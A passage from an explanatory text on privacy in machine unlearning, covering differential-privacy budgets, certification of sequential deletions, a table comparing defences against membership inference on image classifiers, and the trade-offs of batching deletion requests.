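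rounded down, where ε is the total budget and ε′ the cost of one prediction. If 20 models agree on one of ten classes, a standard noisy vote with ε′ = 0.5 picks that class about 94 percent of the time. But with ε = 0.5 and δ at one in a million, the formula allows no predictions at all. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems will rarely give useful settings in practice. In their experiments, much less noise during training was enough to defeat their own attack with a modest loss of accuracy, though a stronger attack might still succeed.

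Even a working guarantee of this kind would not necessarily protect privacy. Chourasia and Shah prove that an algorithm can satisfy it and still expose deleted records, so their remedy applies differential privacy to the records themselves. Papers from late 2026 still differ on whether requests may depend on the released models. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) assumes they do not, while *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) allows them to and certifies the whole sequence of releases. The sequence matters because, as *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains, certifying each released model separately does not certify what the models reveal together.

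### The price of noise and delay

For deep networks, noise strong enough to hide individual records considerably reduces accuracy. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* compared several defences on a small image classifier that the server retrained after each deletion. "Labels only" means the service returns the predicted class without probabilities. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. The attack columns give the share of records that the attacker sorted correctly.

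| Defence | Attack, CIFAR-10 | Model accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack, CINIC-10 | Model accuracy, CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% | 77.2% | 55.6% |
| Labels only | 53.3% | 68.0% | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| Dropout | 43.9% | 63.2% | 58.4% | 54.9% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6% | 49.8% | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7% | 47.0% | 34.9% | 40.1% |

Differential privacy reduced the attack almost to chance but lowered accuracy by up to 21 points. Xue and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their attack fell to between 51 and 53 percent, where chance is 50, but the models lost 33 to 43 points of accuracy. Dropout lowered accuracy far less and removed a good part of the risk. Returning only labels doesn't reduce accuracy, but some customers need the probabilities, for example to decide when a person should check a prediction.

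A server could instead collect deletions and release a new model once a month, which would usually fit within the time European law allows. This works well against the counting attack. If the attacker's deletions from steps 1 and 3 for the same group fall in one batch, they cancel out and the attacker learns nothing from the answer. An attacker who spaces them out gets at most one useful answer a month. However, honest users' data would continue to influence the public model until the next release.

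Batching deletions protects less against membership inference, and may even help the attacker, who needs only one model from before the deletion and one from after it. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, the attack became more accurate as the share of the training set deleted at once rose from 0.1 to 40 percent, probably because larger deletions change the model's predictions more.
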